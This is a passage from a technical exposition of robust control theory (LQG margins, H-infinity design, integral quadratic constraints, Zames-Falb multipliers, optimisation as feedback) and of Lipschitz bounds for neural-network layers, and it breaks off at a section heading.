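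The first results of the repair effort were encouraging. In 1975 Athans's student P. K. Wong proved that if the controller can measure the whole state, and so needs no Kalman filter, the optimal design tolerates any increase in gain or a 50 percent loss in every command channel at once. A year later Safonov and Athans showed that it also tolerates phase shifts of up to 60 degrees.

It remained open whether the full LQG controller had any such guarantee. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered with an abstract of three words: "There are none." His counterexample is an unstable system with two state variables, one command and one noisy measurement. Let q be the weight on errors in the cost, let σ be the intensity of the disturbance, and define

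f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

If the actual command gain is m times the gain the Kalman filter assumes, the loop is unstable whenever m exceeds 1 + 1/(df). For q = σ = 1, this limit is 1.06. For q = σ = 10,000, a gain increase of 0.01 percent destabilizes the loop. Designers at the time often raised these two parameters because they believed this made a controller less sensitive.

The notes *doyle counterexample* compute both ends of the range. With q = σ = 1, the LQG loop is stable only for m between 0.92 and 1.06. With the controller that measures the whole state, the loop is stable for all m above 0.47, and with a conventional industrial controller it is stable for all m above 0.33. The small margins therefore come from the LQG design rather than any special difficulty of the system. Doyle also remarked that similar counterexamples are easy to construct for systems that are stable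 without feedback.

### Disturbances as members of a set

Zames objected to designing for a single known spectrum. In *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, he assumed only that the disturbance belongs to a set, such as all signals that a known filter W can produce from inputs of energy at most one. The designer then minimizes the largest response to any disturbance in the set, which is a weighted H-infinity norm. Zames preferred this approach mainly because gains obey a product rule, which keeps them useful when the plant, the system under control, is itself uncertain. He did not argue that such a set describes disturbances more faithfully than a probability distribution does.

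Unlike the H-infinity norm, the H2 norm of a chain of systems can exceed the product of their individual norms. For two copies of the resonant system above in series, the product of the H2 norms is 2.5, but the H2 norm of the chain is 5.70. The H-infinity norm of the chain is 25.3, the square of the 5.03 for a single copy.

The filter W is essential, as the lag shows. Let the controller subtract k times the lag's output from its input, and let a disturbance add to that output. Feedback multiplies the effect of the disturbance by the sensitivity function,

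S(s) = (s + 1)/(s + 1 + 2k).

At k = 5, feedback reduces slow disturbances to 1/11 of their size. But S approaches 1 at high frequencies for every k, so its peak is 1 with or without feedback, and minimizing the peak gives no reason to prefer a good controller to none. With the filter W = 1/(s+1), which weakens fast disturbances, the norm of WS is 1/(1 + 2k). This norm is 1 at k = 0 and 1/11 at k = 5, and we can make it as small as we like by raising k.

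Some plants do not allow this. One example is (1−s)/(s+1)², whose output first moves in the wrong direction after a sudden constant input. Its transfer function is zero at s = 1, so S equals 1 there with any stabilizing controller. The magnitude of a stable transfer function at a point in the right half-plane is never larger than its peak over frequencies, by the maximum modulus principle. The norm of WS is therefore at least W(1) = 0.5 for every stabilizing controller.

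### Designing the controller

In the general design problem, the plant receives disturbances w and commands u. It produces measurements y, which go to the controller, and errors z, which the designer wants to keep small. The designer chooses a number γ and looks for a controller that stabilizes the loop and keeps the gain from w to z below γ.

By 1984 researchers could solve this problem in principle, but the method required a series of increasingly large equations and often produced very complicated controllers. Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, reduced it to two matrix equations of the size of the plant. Suppose that the state follows dx/dt = Ax + B₁w + B₂u and that z consists of C₁x and u. The equation for control is then

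AᵀX + XA + X(B₁B₁ᵀ/γ² − B₂B₂ᵀ)X + C₁ᵀC₁ = 0.

An equation like this, quadratic in an unknown matrix, is called a Riccati equation. A similar one, with solution Y, describes how well the controller can estimate the state from its measurements. A suitable controller exists exactly when both equations have stabilizing solutions without negative eigenvalues and the largest eigenvalue of XY is less than γ². The controller needs no more state variables than the plant. The designer can find the smallest possible γ by bisection.

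The equation has a natural reading as a game. One player chooses the commands u to minimize

∫ ( |z|² − γ²|w|² ) dt,

and the other chooses the disturbance w to maximize it. If the first player can keep the integral from becoming positive when the plant starts at rest, the gain from w to z is at most γ. The solution X gives the best strategy for each side, u = −B₂ᵀXx and w = B₁ᵀXx/γ². When the controller cannot see the whole state, it runs an estimator that assumes the disturbance follows this worst strategy. Safonov and Fan trace the approach to work on games by Medanic in 1967 and by Mageirou and Ho in 1977, which others rediscovered a decade later. Robust reinforcement learning, covered below, uses the same kind of game to train neural-network controllers.

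We can solve the game by hand for the lag. Let dx/dt = −x + 2(w + u), let z consist of x and u, and let the controller measure x exactly. The equation becomes

4(1 − 1/γ²)X² + 2X − 1 = 0,

and the command is u = −kx with k = 2X. For γ = 1, the solution is X = 1/2, so the controller plays u = −x, the worst disturbance is w = x, and the two cancel. As γ decreases, the feedback becomes stronger, until at γ = 2/√5 ≈ 0.894 it reaches k = 2. Below that value the equation has no real solution, and no linear controller can achieve the goal. As γ goes to infinity, the disturbance drops out of the equation, and the result is the H2 controller, with k = 0.618.

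### Stability under every perturbation of bounded gain

The small-gain theorem is often too cautious about a particular component, as the lag with negative feedback showed. If an engineer knows nothing about a component except a bound on its gain, however, the theorem's condition is exactly right. Let M be a stable linear system in a feedback loop with an unknown stable linear system Δ. The loop is stable for every Δ of gain at most δ if and only if

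‖M‖∞ < 1/δ.

The small-gain theorem proves that this condition is sufficient. To show that it is also necessary, suppose that it fails, and let ω₀ be the frequency at which M has its peak. We can then build a perturbation that destabilizes the loop:

Δ(s) = ± (1/‖M‖∞) (a − s)/(a + s), with a > 0.

The fraction (a − s)/(a + s) has size 1 at every frequency, so the gain of Δ is 1/‖M‖∞, which is at most δ. The fraction also shifts the phase of a sine wave by an angle between 0 and 180 degrees that depends on a, and the sign in front can add another 180 degrees. We can therefore choose a and the sign so that a sine wave of frequency ω₀ returns around the loop with its original size and phase, and so persists forever. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum give the construction for a peak at frequency zero, where a constant Δ is enough.

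For the resonant system 1/(s² + 0.2s + 1), the perturbation is Δ = 0.199(s − 0.895)/(s + 0.895). With this Δ the loop oscillates indefinitely, although the gain of Δ is only 0.199. A constant Δ would have to reach 1 to destabilize the same loop. The test is exact if Δ can have any dynamics, but five times too strict if the engineer knows Δ is constant. The next section covers integral quadratic constraints, which can use such knowledge.

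With a filter W, the test can also account for a model that is accurate for slow signals and poor for fast ones. Suppose the true plant is P(1 + ΔW), where P is the model, Δ has gain at most 1, and |W(jω)| is the largest relative error at frequency ω. The loop with controller C is stable for every such Δ exactly when ‖WT‖∞ < 1, where T = PC/(1 + PC).

This condition can prove stability for the lag with negative feedback of k = 5, where the plain small-gain theorem was inconclusive. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum give a filter that covers all delays up to 0.1 seconds. Adjusting it to cover delays up to τ gives a norm of 21/(11 + 1/τ), so the test guarantees stability for every delay below 0.1 seconds. The true limit is about 0.17 seconds. The test gives a lower limit because the filter covers every perturbation as large as the one the delay causes, including many that no delay can produce.

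Kwakernaak warns against making robustness the only goal. If the plant is stable, the designer can make T zero by switching the controller off. The loop then tolerates any perturbation that leaves the plant stable, but it does not reduce the effect of disturbances. Since S + T = 1, the designer cannot make S and T both small at the same frequency.

### Bode's integral

Feedback that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies usually amplifies them at others. Hendrik Bode proved this in 1945 for loops whose components are stable. Let L be the transfer function once around the loop, so that S = 1/(1 + L), and suppose that L falls off at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. Then

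∫₀^∞ ln |S(jω)| dω = 0.

The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas cancel. If L has unstable poles (values of s in the right half of the complex plane where L becomes infinite), the integral equals π times the sum of their real parts, so the area of amplification is larger than the area of reduction.

This rule does not apply to the single lag, because its gain falls only as 1/ω, but it does apply to two lags in series. With L = 10/(s+1)², feedback reduces very slow disturbances to 1/11 of their size. It amplifies disturbances at frequencies above 2.45, by a factor of up to 1.87 at a frequency of 3.6. Extra lags in motors and sensors make the gain of most real loops fall at least as fast as 1/ω².

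The formula alone does not force a high peak, since the amplification could be slight and spread over a very wide range of frequencies. But Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum show that limiting the loop's bandwidth, the range of frequencies in which L is large, also limits the amplification that can occur above that range. Strong suppression in one part of the band then produces a peak in another. In an H-infinity design, the filter W can shift the amplification to other frequencies but cannot eliminate it.

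### The price of planning for the worst

A controller designed for the worst disturbance can perform poorly against ordinary ones. The lag from the design example shows how much, with both norms measured from w to z:

| Controller | Feedback strength k | H-infinity norm | H2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| H2 design | 0.618 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| H-infinity design | 2 | 0.89 | 1.41 |

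The H-infinity design improves the worst case by about 15 percent over the H2 design. Against white noise, however, it does no better than no controller, because its control effort cancels the benefit of the smaller errors.

Karapetyan, Iannelli and Lygeros (2022), in *On the Regret of H∞ Control*, measure this price as regret, the controller's cost minus the cost of the best commands that someone who knew all future disturbances could have chosen. If the worst disturbance occurs, the regret is zero. Otherwise it is at most

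k₁‖Δw‖ + k₂‖Δw‖²,

where Δw is the difference between the actual disturbance and the worst one, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the system. They also study an optimistic controller, which acts on a forecast of the disturbance as if it were certain. For a forecast error of the same size as Δw, its bound is strictly lower. This compares two upper bounds, so it does not prove that the optimistic controller does better in any particular case. In simulations of a system with one state variable, the highest regrets they observed grew at about the rate that the bounds predict.

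Some researchers design controllers to minimize regret. *Regret-Optimal LQR Control* (2021) describes H-infinity controllers as overly conservative and H2 controllers as too sensitive to model errors. It derives a controller that minimizes the largest regret over all disturbances of bounded energy. This is still a worst-case design, but it no longer sacrifices performance to guard against disturbances that even a controller with perfect foresight would handle poorly. *Robust Regret Optimal Control* (2023) extends the approach to plants with uncertain models.

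## Integral quadratic constraints

An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) is a quadratic inequality that a component's input and output signals always satisfy. The simplest example is a bound on the component's gain. Other IQCs describe properties that a gain bound does not capture, such as the sign of the output or the steepness of a nonlinear function. An engineer can combine several IQCs in one stability test.

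IQCs address a problem older than the small-gain theorem. In 1944 Anatoly Lur'e and V. N. Postnikov asked when a loop made of a known linear system and a partly unknown nonlinear function is stable. Two later conjectures would have made it enough to test linear functions, but both are false, as the LTH lecture slides *Absolute stability, dissipativity and IQCs* (2017) point out. A proof of stability therefore has to deal with the nonlinear functions directly. The first conjecture, made by Mark Aizerman in 1949, was that if the loop is stable with every constant multiplier between 0 and k, it is also stable with every function whose output lies between 0 and k times its input. In 1957 Rudolf Kalman conjectured the same for functions whose slope lies between 0 and k.

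Vladimir Yakubovich introduced IQCs for this purpose in the 1970s. Megretski and Rantzer (1995) built a general theory on them in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*. The theory became widely known through a 1997 journal article of the same title.

### Definition

Let Δ be a component that turns an input v into an output w. In the frequency domain, Δ satisfies the IQC defined by Π if

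∫ (v̂, ŵ)\* Π(jω) (v̂, ŵ) dω ≥ 0

for every input v of finite energy. The hats denote Fourier transforms, the star denotes the conjugate transpose, and Π(jω) is a matrix that equals its own conjugate transpose. For a component with one input and one output, the integrand is

Π₁₁|v̂|² + 2 Re(Π₁₂ v̂\*ŵ) + Π₂₂|ŵ|².

If Π is the same at every frequency, Parseval's theorem turns this into a constraint in the time domain:

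∫₀^∞ (Π₁₁v² + 2Π₁₂vw + Π₂₂w²) dt ≥ 0.

If Π varies with frequency, we pass v and w through a stable filter. The constraint is then ∫ zᵀMz dt ≥ 0, where z is the filter's output and M is a constant matrix.

A hard IQC holds when we stop the integral at any time T. A soft IQC need hold only for the whole integral. For example, let w = φ(v), where φ is an increasing function with φ(0) = 0, and let F(v) be the area under φ between 0 and v. The product of dv/dt and w is the rate of change of F(v). If v starts and ends at zero, then

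−∫₀^∞ (dv/dt) w dt = 0,

which satisfies the constraint. Up to time T, however, the same expression equals −F(v(T)), which is negative whenever v(T) is not zero. This soft IQC is the basis of a stability test that Vasile Popov published around 1960.

### Four constraints

The following constraints are enough for most of what comes later. δv is the difference between two inputs, and δw is the difference between the two resulting outputs.

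| Fact about the component | Constraint | Rows of Π |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at most γ | ∫ (γ²v² − w²) dt ≥ 0 | (γ², 0), (0, −1) |
| Passivity | ∫ 2vw dt ≥ 0 | (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| Sector from α to β | 2(w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0 | (−2αβ, α + β), (α + β, −2) |
| Slope between 0 and 1 | 2δw(δv − δw) ≥ 0 | (0, 1), (1, −2), applied to differences |

The term passivity comes from electrical circuits. If v is a voltage and w is a current, their product is the power that the component absorbs, and a passive component never returns more energy than it has absorbed. A sector constraint says that the graph of a function w of v lies between two lines through the origin, w = αv and w = βv, with α ≤ β. This means that (w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0 at every instant, so the integral of this product over time is nonnegative.

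The slope constraint is the same kind of statement about every pair of points on the graph. To derive it, take two different inputs a and b and let

r = (φ(a) − φ(b)) / (a − b)

be the slope between them. By assumption r lies between 0 and 1. Since δw = rδv,

δw(δv − δw) = r(1 − r)(δv)² ≥ 0.

If the inputs are equal, both sides are zero. The converse also holds, because the product is nonnegative only if δw lies between 0 and δv. For example, ReLU sends 3 to 3 and −1 to 0, so δv = 4, δw = 3 and the product is 3. A Lipschitz constant of 1 allows any δw from −4 to 4, whereas the slope constraint allows only 0 to 4.

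Turner (2021) notes in *Zames-Falb Multipliers* that a slope restriction implies a sector constraint if φ(0) = 0, but the converse is false. For example, the function x sin(x²) from the first section lies in the sector from −1 to 1 but has unbounded slope.

Each neuron in a layer has its own slope inequality, and we can add these inequalities after multiplying each by a nonnegative weight. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, describe a whole network this way, with one weight per neuron. A later section uses the same inequality to bound a network's Lipschitz constant.

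### The stability theorem

Put Δ in a loop with a stable linear system G:

v = Gw + f and w = Δ(v) + e,

where e and f are outside signals. Suppose that Δ is causal and has finite gain. Megretski and Rantzer prove that the loop is stable if some Π satisfies three premises:

- For every number τ from 0 to 1, the loop with τΔ in place of Δ is well-posed.
- For every such τ, the component τΔ satisfies the IQC defined by Π.
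- There is an ε > 0 such that, at every frequency, (G, I)\* Π (G, I) ≤ −εI.

In the last premise, (G, I) is the matrix G(jω) stacked on an identity matrix. The premise says that every nonzero signal pair the linear system can produce violates the constraint that Δ always satisfies. No nonzero signal of finite energy can then circulate in the loop without outside input. This is a separation of graphs, as in the section on the small-gain theorem. It also gives a bound,

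‖v‖ ≤ c‖v − τGΔ(v)‖,

with the same constant c for every τ.

The bound applies only to signals of finite energy, so the other two premises are needed to rule out signals that grow forever. At τ = 0 there is no feedback, and the loop is stable because G is. If the loop is stable at some τ, then by a small-gain argument it stays stable when τ increases by less than 1/(c‖G‖‖Δ‖), where ‖G‖ and ‖Δ‖ are the gains. Because c does not depend on τ, a finite number of equal steps reaches τ = 1.

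The theorem would be false if only Δ had to satisfy the IQC. If G = 2/(s+1) and Δ is the identity, the loop is the unstable equation dy/dt = y. The identity satisfies the constraint −∫(w − v)² dt ≥ 0, with equality. The corresponding expression for G, −|1 − G(jω)|², equals −1 at every frequency, so the last premise also holds. But τ times the identity violates the constraint for every τ below 1, and the loop loses stability when τ reaches 0.5.

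### Small gain and passivity as special cases

With the gain constraint from the table, the last premise becomes

γ²|G(jω)|² − 1 ≤ −ε,

which holds exactly when γ‖G‖∞ < 1. Multiplying Δ by τ only lowers its gain, so τΔ satisfies the constraint automatically. This is the small-gain theorem for a linear G.

With the passivity constraint, the premise becomes 2 Re G(jω) ≤ −ε. If we write the loop with negative feedback, so that the linear system is H = −G, this means the real part of H(jω) is positive and bounded away from zero. Teel and colleagues give the corresponding passivity theorem for general systems, which requires both components to be passive and at least one to be passive with some margin.

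Many ordinary systems fail the test in this form, including the lag, whose real part 2/(1 + ω²) approaches zero at high frequencies. Megretski and Rantzer therefore add a small multiple of a gain bound to the passivity constraint:

∫ (2vw + εv² − εw²/‖Δ‖²) dt ≥ 0.

This combined constraint proves that the negative feedback loop between the lag and any passive component of finite gain is stable, provided that the loops with τΔ are well-posed.

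### The lag under negative feedback

The small-gain theorem could not prove the lag stable under negative feedback of strength 0.5 or more. A sector constraint removes the limit. Let the feedback subtract φ(y) from the lag's input, where φ is any function in the sector from 0 to k. Putting the minus sign into the linear system gives G = −2/(s+1), and the last premise of the theorem asks whether

2k Re G(jω) − 2 = −4k/(1 + ω²) − 2

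is negative at every frequency. It is never above −2, for any positive k. Shrinking φ by a factor τ keeps it in the sector, and the loop is well-posed if φ is Lipschitz, because the lag does not respond instantly. The loop is therefore stable for every positive feedback strength, even if the feedback is nonlinear or its strength changes with time.

We can also bound the loop's gain. With a disturbance d, the equation is dy/dt = −y − 2φ(y) + 2d. Multiplying by y gives

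d(y²/2)/dt = −y² − 2yφ(y) + 2yd ≤ −y² + 2yd,

because yφ(y) is never negative. Integrating as in the first section shows that the gain from d to y is at most 2. If the slope of φ is never negative, the same steps apply to the difference of two responses, so the incremental gain is at most 2 as well.

### Adding weighted inequalities

The S-procedure is a way to prove one quadratic inequality from others. Suppose that we know q₁ ≥ 0, …, qₙ ≥ 0 and want to prove q₀ ≤ 0. It is enough to find weights λ₁, …, λₙ, none of them negative, for which

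q₀ + λ₁q₁ + … + λₙqₙ ≤ 0

holds for all values of the variables. Wherever the known inequalities hold, the added terms are nonnegative, so q₀ cannot be positive. The condition is linear in the weights, so a semidefinite program can search for them.

The method can miss conclusions that are true. If a memoryless component has gain at most 1 and its output never has the opposite sign to its input, then w lies between 0 and v, and so w(v − w) ≥ 0. Yet we cannot prove this by weighting the two facts. We would need

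λ₁(v² − w²) + λ₂vw ≤ vw − w²

for all v and w. Setting w = 0 forces λ₁ to be zero, and setting v = 0 then requires 0 ≤ −w², which is false.

The weights fail because they use only the integrals of the two facts, and some components with memory satisfy both integral constraints but not the sector constraint. One example is (s+1)/(3s² + 3.2s + 1), which is passive and has gain 1. Megretski and Rantzer report that, more generally, if no choice of weights proves stability, some bounded component satisfies all the listed IQCs and destabilizes the loop. The test therefore uses all the information in the IQCs, but the engineer may know that the destabilizing component is not the one in the loop. In that case, it helps to list the sector constraint separately instead of relying on gain and passivity to imply it.

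### From all frequencies to one LMI

The last premise of the stability theorem is a condition at infinitely many frequencies. The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma replaces it with a single LMI. Write G as dx/dt = Ax + Bw, v = Cx, with A stable and Π constant. Substituting v = Cx turns the constraint into a quadratic expression in x and w, with some matrix M. The lemma says that this expression is negative at every frequency, including the infinite one, if and only if there is a symmetric matrix P for which

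(AᵀP + PA, PB; BᵀP, 0) + M

has only negative eigenvalues. The semicolon separates the block rows.

One direction is short. At frequency ω the signals obey jωx̂ = Ax̂ + Bŵ, so the terms that contain P add up to

x̂\*P(jωx̂) + (jωx̂)\*Px̂ = 0.

The P terms contribute nothing at any frequency, so if the whole matrix is negative, the part with M must be negative too. The converse is much harder to prove. The bounded real lemma is the case where the constraint is a gain bound. The course description for KTH's *Input/Output Stability and Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2000) calls the full lemma "perhaps the single most important result in control theory", because it also connects these tests to optimal control and Riccati equations.

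For the lag with feedback in the sector from 0 to k, we have A = −1, B = −2 and C = 1. Multiplying the sector constraint by a weight λ gives the matrix with rows

(−2P, λk − 2P) and (λk − 2P, −2λ).

Choosing P = 1 and λ = 2/k makes the off-diagonal entries zero and leaves −2 and −4/k on the diagonal. The LMI therefore holds for every positive k, so y² decreases whenever y is nonzero and there is no disturbance.

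With several constraints, M is a weighted sum of their matrices, and the solver finds P and the weights together. If Π varies with frequency, x also includes the filter's internal variables, which makes the LMI larger.

### Multipliers

A multiplier is a weight on an IQC. It may depend on frequency, so the engineer can emphasize a different property of the component in each frequency range. *A "Mixed" Small Gain and Passivity Theorem*, by Griggs, Anderson and Lanzon, gives the example of a negative feedback loop of 3/((s+1)(s+2)) and 13/((s+3)(s+4)). The gains are 1.5 and 1.08, so their product exceeds one and the small-gain theorem does not apply. The passivity theorem does not apply either, because the real part of the first system's frequency response is negative above a frequency of 1.41. But both systems are passive at frequencies below 1.4 and have gain less than one at frequencies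 above 1. With a weight that shifts from passivity to gain between these frequencies, the engineer can prove that the loop is stable.

Multipliers also solve a problem from the previous section. The H-infinity test allowed the resonant system 1/(s² + 0.2s + 1) a feedback component of gain only up to 0.199, although a constant would have to reach 1 to destabilize the loop. If w = δv for a real constant δ, then v̂\*ŵ = δ|v̂|² is a real number at every frequency. Its imaginary part is zero, so we may add any multiple of it to the gain constraint. If |δ| is at most r, the test becomes

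r²|G(jω)|² − 1 + 2y(ω) Im G(jω) < 0,

where we can choose y(ω) freely at each positive frequency. The imaginary part of G is negative at all positive frequencies, so a large enough y makes the expression negative near the resonance. At frequency zero the imaginary part vanishes and G = 1, which leaves the condition r < 1. The test now gives the true limit.

The most powerful widely used multipliers for slope-restricted functions are named after George Zames and Peter Falb, who formalized an idea of R. O'Shea in 1968. Turner derives them from the fact that the area F under an increasing function φ is convex. Convexity gives

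(a − b)φ(a) ≥ F(a) − F(b)

for any two numbers a and b. Let a be the value of a signal v at time t, and let b be its value at time t − τ. When we integrate over all time, the right side cancels, because delaying a signal does not change its total area. What remains is

∫ v(t)φ(v(t)) dt ≥ ∫ v(t − τ)φ(v(t)) dt.

The output of an increasing function therefore correlates with its own input at least as strongly as with any delayed or advanced copy of that input. Each time shift τ gives one such inequality. A Zames–Falb multiplier combines these inequalities using nonnegative weights that add up to at most one. If φ is odd (φ(−v) = −φ(v)), the weights may also be negative, as long as their absolute values add up to at most one. If the slope of φ lies between 0 and k, we replace v by v − w/k, because w is also an increasing function of that difference.

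Megretski and Rantzer show how much each fact adds. Their plant is s²/(s³ + 2s² + 2s + 1), under negative feedback of strength k through a limiter that cuts signals off at ±1:

| Information about the limiter | Stability proved for k up to |
|---|---|
| Gain at most 1 | 1.37 |
| Sector from 0 to 1 | 8.12 |
| Sector and Popov's constraint | 8.90 |
| Zames–Falb multiplier | no limit |

These multipliers are more powerful, but they do not bound incremental gain. Two responses of ReLU show why. Suppose the two inputs are −3 and −1 at one time step, 0 and 1 at the next, and equal at all other times. The input differences are then 2 and 1, and the output differences are 0 and 1. The output differences have a larger inner product with the input differences delayed by one step than with the current ones, which is impossible for the input and output signals of an increasing function. *Multipliers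 for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities* (Heath, Das and Carrasco, 2025) shows that a suitable multiplier still guarantees low sensitivity to noise if the other external signals settle to constants. With periodic inputs, though, such a loop can apparently respond at a different period or even chaotically. The slope inequality with constant weights can still provide a guarantee for any two inputs.

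Joaquín Carrasco conjectured that whenever the Zames–Falb test fails, some slope-restricted function destabilizes the loop. Kharitenko (2026) disproved this in *Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails*, starting from a small counterexample that ChatGPT 5.5 had found for signals with two time steps. For one discrete-time system, Zames–Falb multipliers prove stability only for slopes up to about 1.841. Kharitenko's test uses a larger family of quadratic inequalities and proves stability up to 2.1466, and the loop is known to be unstable from 2.1471. The new test requires a lot of computation because the number of matrices to check grows like the factorial of the number of time steps.

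### Gradient descent as a feedback loop

Gradient descent minimizes a function f by taking repeated steps against its gradient:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α∇f(xₖ),

where α is the step size. Lessard, Recht and Packard (2014), in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, treated this as a feedback loop. The linear component adds up the steps, and the nonlinear component computes the gradient. Convergence to the minimum is then a question of stability.

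Suppose that f is convex and its gradient has slopes between m and L, with 0 < m < L. Let x be the current distance from the minimum, as a vector, and let g be the gradient there. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so it satisfies the sector constraint

(g − mx)ᵀ(Lx − g) ≥ 0.

To find how fast the distance shrinks, write p = g − mx. The constraint becomes pᵀ((L − m)x − p) ≥ 0, and the next distance is x − αg = (1 − αm)x − αp. Its squared length is

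(1 − αm)²‖x‖² − 2α(1 − αm)xᵀp + α²‖p‖².

Now apply the S-procedure. Adding the constraint with weight λ = 2α(1 − αm)/(L − m) cancels the middle term and leaves

(1 − αm)²‖x‖² + (α² − λ)‖p‖².

If α is at most 2/(L + m), then λ is nonnegative and at least α², so the last term is never positive. Each step therefore multiplies the distance by at most 1 − αm. For larger steps, the same calculation with Lx − g in place of p gives αL − 1. The rate for any positive step size is

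ρ = max(|1 − αm|, |1 − αL|).

The best step size is 2/(L + m), which gives ρ = (L − m)/(L + m). With m = 1 and L = 25, each step reduces the distance to the minimum by at least 7.7 percent, so 87 steps reduce it at least a thousandfold. As Lessard and colleagues point out, the proof uses only the sector constraint on f, so the rate holds even if f changes from step to step, as long as the minimum does not move.

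Analyzing methods with momentum, which also use the previous step, requires more information than the sector constraint contains. For Nesterov's accelerated method, the sector constraint alone proves convergence only for L/m below about 11.7. Adding a Zames–Falb inequality with a delay of one step takes into account that f stays the same from step to step, and gives a slightly better rate than Nesterov's own proof. The semidefinite programs are so small that a laptop typically solves one in less than 10 milliseconds.

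For the heavy-ball method, an older form of momentum, Lessard and colleagues could prove convergence with the same two inequalities only up to L/m of about 18. They therefore looked for a counterexample at a larger ratio, and found a function of one variable whose gradient has slope 25 below x = 1, slope 1 between 1 and 2, and slope 25 above 2. With the step size and momentum that are optimal for quadratic functions with the same L/m, the method reduces the error on those functions by about a third per step. With the same settings on the counterexample, starting from x = 3.3, it settles into a permanent oscillation and never reaches the minimum.

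## Bounding a network by multiplying the norms of its layers

The simplest Lipschitz bound for a neural network is the product of its layers' spectral norms. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used it to study why image classifiers are so sensitive to adversarial perturbations. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) believe this was the first upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, as they write in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*.

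Szegedy and colleagues studied AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with eight layers of weights. In a sample of 64 images, perturbations averaging about 0.0065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify pictures it had recognized correctly. To see where this sensitivity might come from, they computed the spectral norm of each layer. The norms were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three dense layers. Their product is about 790,000, so the bound guarantees only that a perturbation of length 0.001 moves the score vector by at most 790.

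Szegedy and colleagues concluded that instability can begin in the first layer, but they stressed that they had computed only upper bounds. A bound that is small compared with the differences between scores guarantees that there are no adversarial perturbations, but a large bound does not show that they exist. The comparison with scores is necessary because, as *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) points out, rescaling a network's output changes its Lipschitz constant but none of its predictions.

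### Deriving the bound

The first section obtained this bound by multiplying the constants of the layers. A more detailed derivation also shows where it overestimates. Take a network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_K, and compare its outputs for two inputs x and x′. The biases cancel, and each ReLU multiplies the difference between its two inputs by a slope between 0 and 1. If we put the slopes of layer k on the diagonal of a matrix D_k, then

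f(x) − f(x′) = W_K D_{K−1} W_{K−1} ⋯ D₁ W₁ (x − x′).

None of the matrices D_k has a spectral norm above 1, so submultiplicativity gives the norm-product bound:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖W_K‖ ⋯ ‖W₁‖ ‖x − x′‖.

The first formula is exact, so all of the overestimation comes from replacing each matrix with its norm.

This argument uses the multiplication of gains from control theory, but not the small-gain theorem. A feedforward network has no loop, so the product does not have to be less than one. A product of 790,000 still gives a valid, though weak, bound. If a feedback loop had a gain that large, the small-gain theorem would not determine whether it was stable.

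### Constants for common layers

Other parts of a network contribute their own factors to the product:

| Part | Lipschitz constant, or a bound on it |
|---|---|
| Dense layer | Spectral norm of the weight matrix |
| Convolution | Peak of its frequency response |
| ReLU, tanh | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 |
| GELU | About 1.13 |
| Max-pooling | √n, if a pixel belongs to at most n windows |
| Average pooling, windows of m pixels | √(n/m) |
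| Batch normalization after training | Largest factor by which it scales any channel |
| Residual block x + g(x) | 1 + the constant of g |

The activation constants come from *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), which corrects an earlier value of 1 for the sigmoid. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has a constant slightly above 1, so twelve GELU layers multiply the bound by about 4.3. Attention layers need separate treatment and are covered in a later section.

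A convolutional layer slides a small filter across an image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. This makes it like the linear systems in the section on the H-infinity norm, with position in place of time, so its norm is also the peak of a frequency response. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour multiplies a wave of frequency ω by e^(jω) − 1. The magnitude of this factor is largest when the pixels in a row alternate between 1 and −1, where it equals 2. If the image has several channels, such as red, green and blue, the response at each frequency is a matrix, and the layer's norm is the largest singular value among these matrices.

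*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) computes all the singular values this way in two lines of code. For an n-by-n image with m channels, the number of steps grows like n²m²(m + log n), compared with n⁶m³ if we write out the layer as one large matrix. With n = 32 and m = 64, that is roughly a million times fewer steps.

The formula from Sedghi and colleagues assumes that the filter wraps around from one edge of the image to the other. Most networks pad the edges with zeros instead, so the formula can slightly underestimate the norm. On a row of three pixels, the subtracting filter has norm 1.73 with wrap-around and 1.80 with zero padding. The formula uses only the frequencies that fit the image exactly. The peak over all frequencies, which is 2 for this filter, is a valid upper bound in both cases.

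A common shortcut is to arrange the filter's weights in a small matrix and use the norm of that matrix instead. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, tried this on random filters and got values very different from the true norm. The shortcut does not give a valid bound, because its value can be smaller than the true norm. For a 3-by-3 filter of ones, it gives 3, but the filter multiplies a uniform image by 9.

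Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each window of pixels. Szegedy and colleagues gave it a Lipschitz constant of 1, which is correct if the windows do not overlap. If they do, one pixel can set the output of several windows, and *Lipschitz-Margin Training* derives a factor of √n, where n is the largest number of windows a pixel can belong to. AlexNet's pooling windows are three pixels wide and move in steps of two, so a pixel can belong to four windows and each pooling layer can double a perturbation. Three such layers raise the bound from 790,000 to about 6.3 million, not counting the normalization layers.

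A residual block adds its input to the output of its inner layers, and the bound 1 + Lip(g) follows from the triangle inequality. For two blocks whose inner layers have constants a and b, the bound is

(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab,

with one term for each route that a signal can take through the blocks. Luo and colleagues prove a similar sum over routes for any network without loops. The sum ignores cancellation between routes. If g(x) = −x/2, for example, the block halves every difference, but the bound is 1.5.

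### The network that computes |x|

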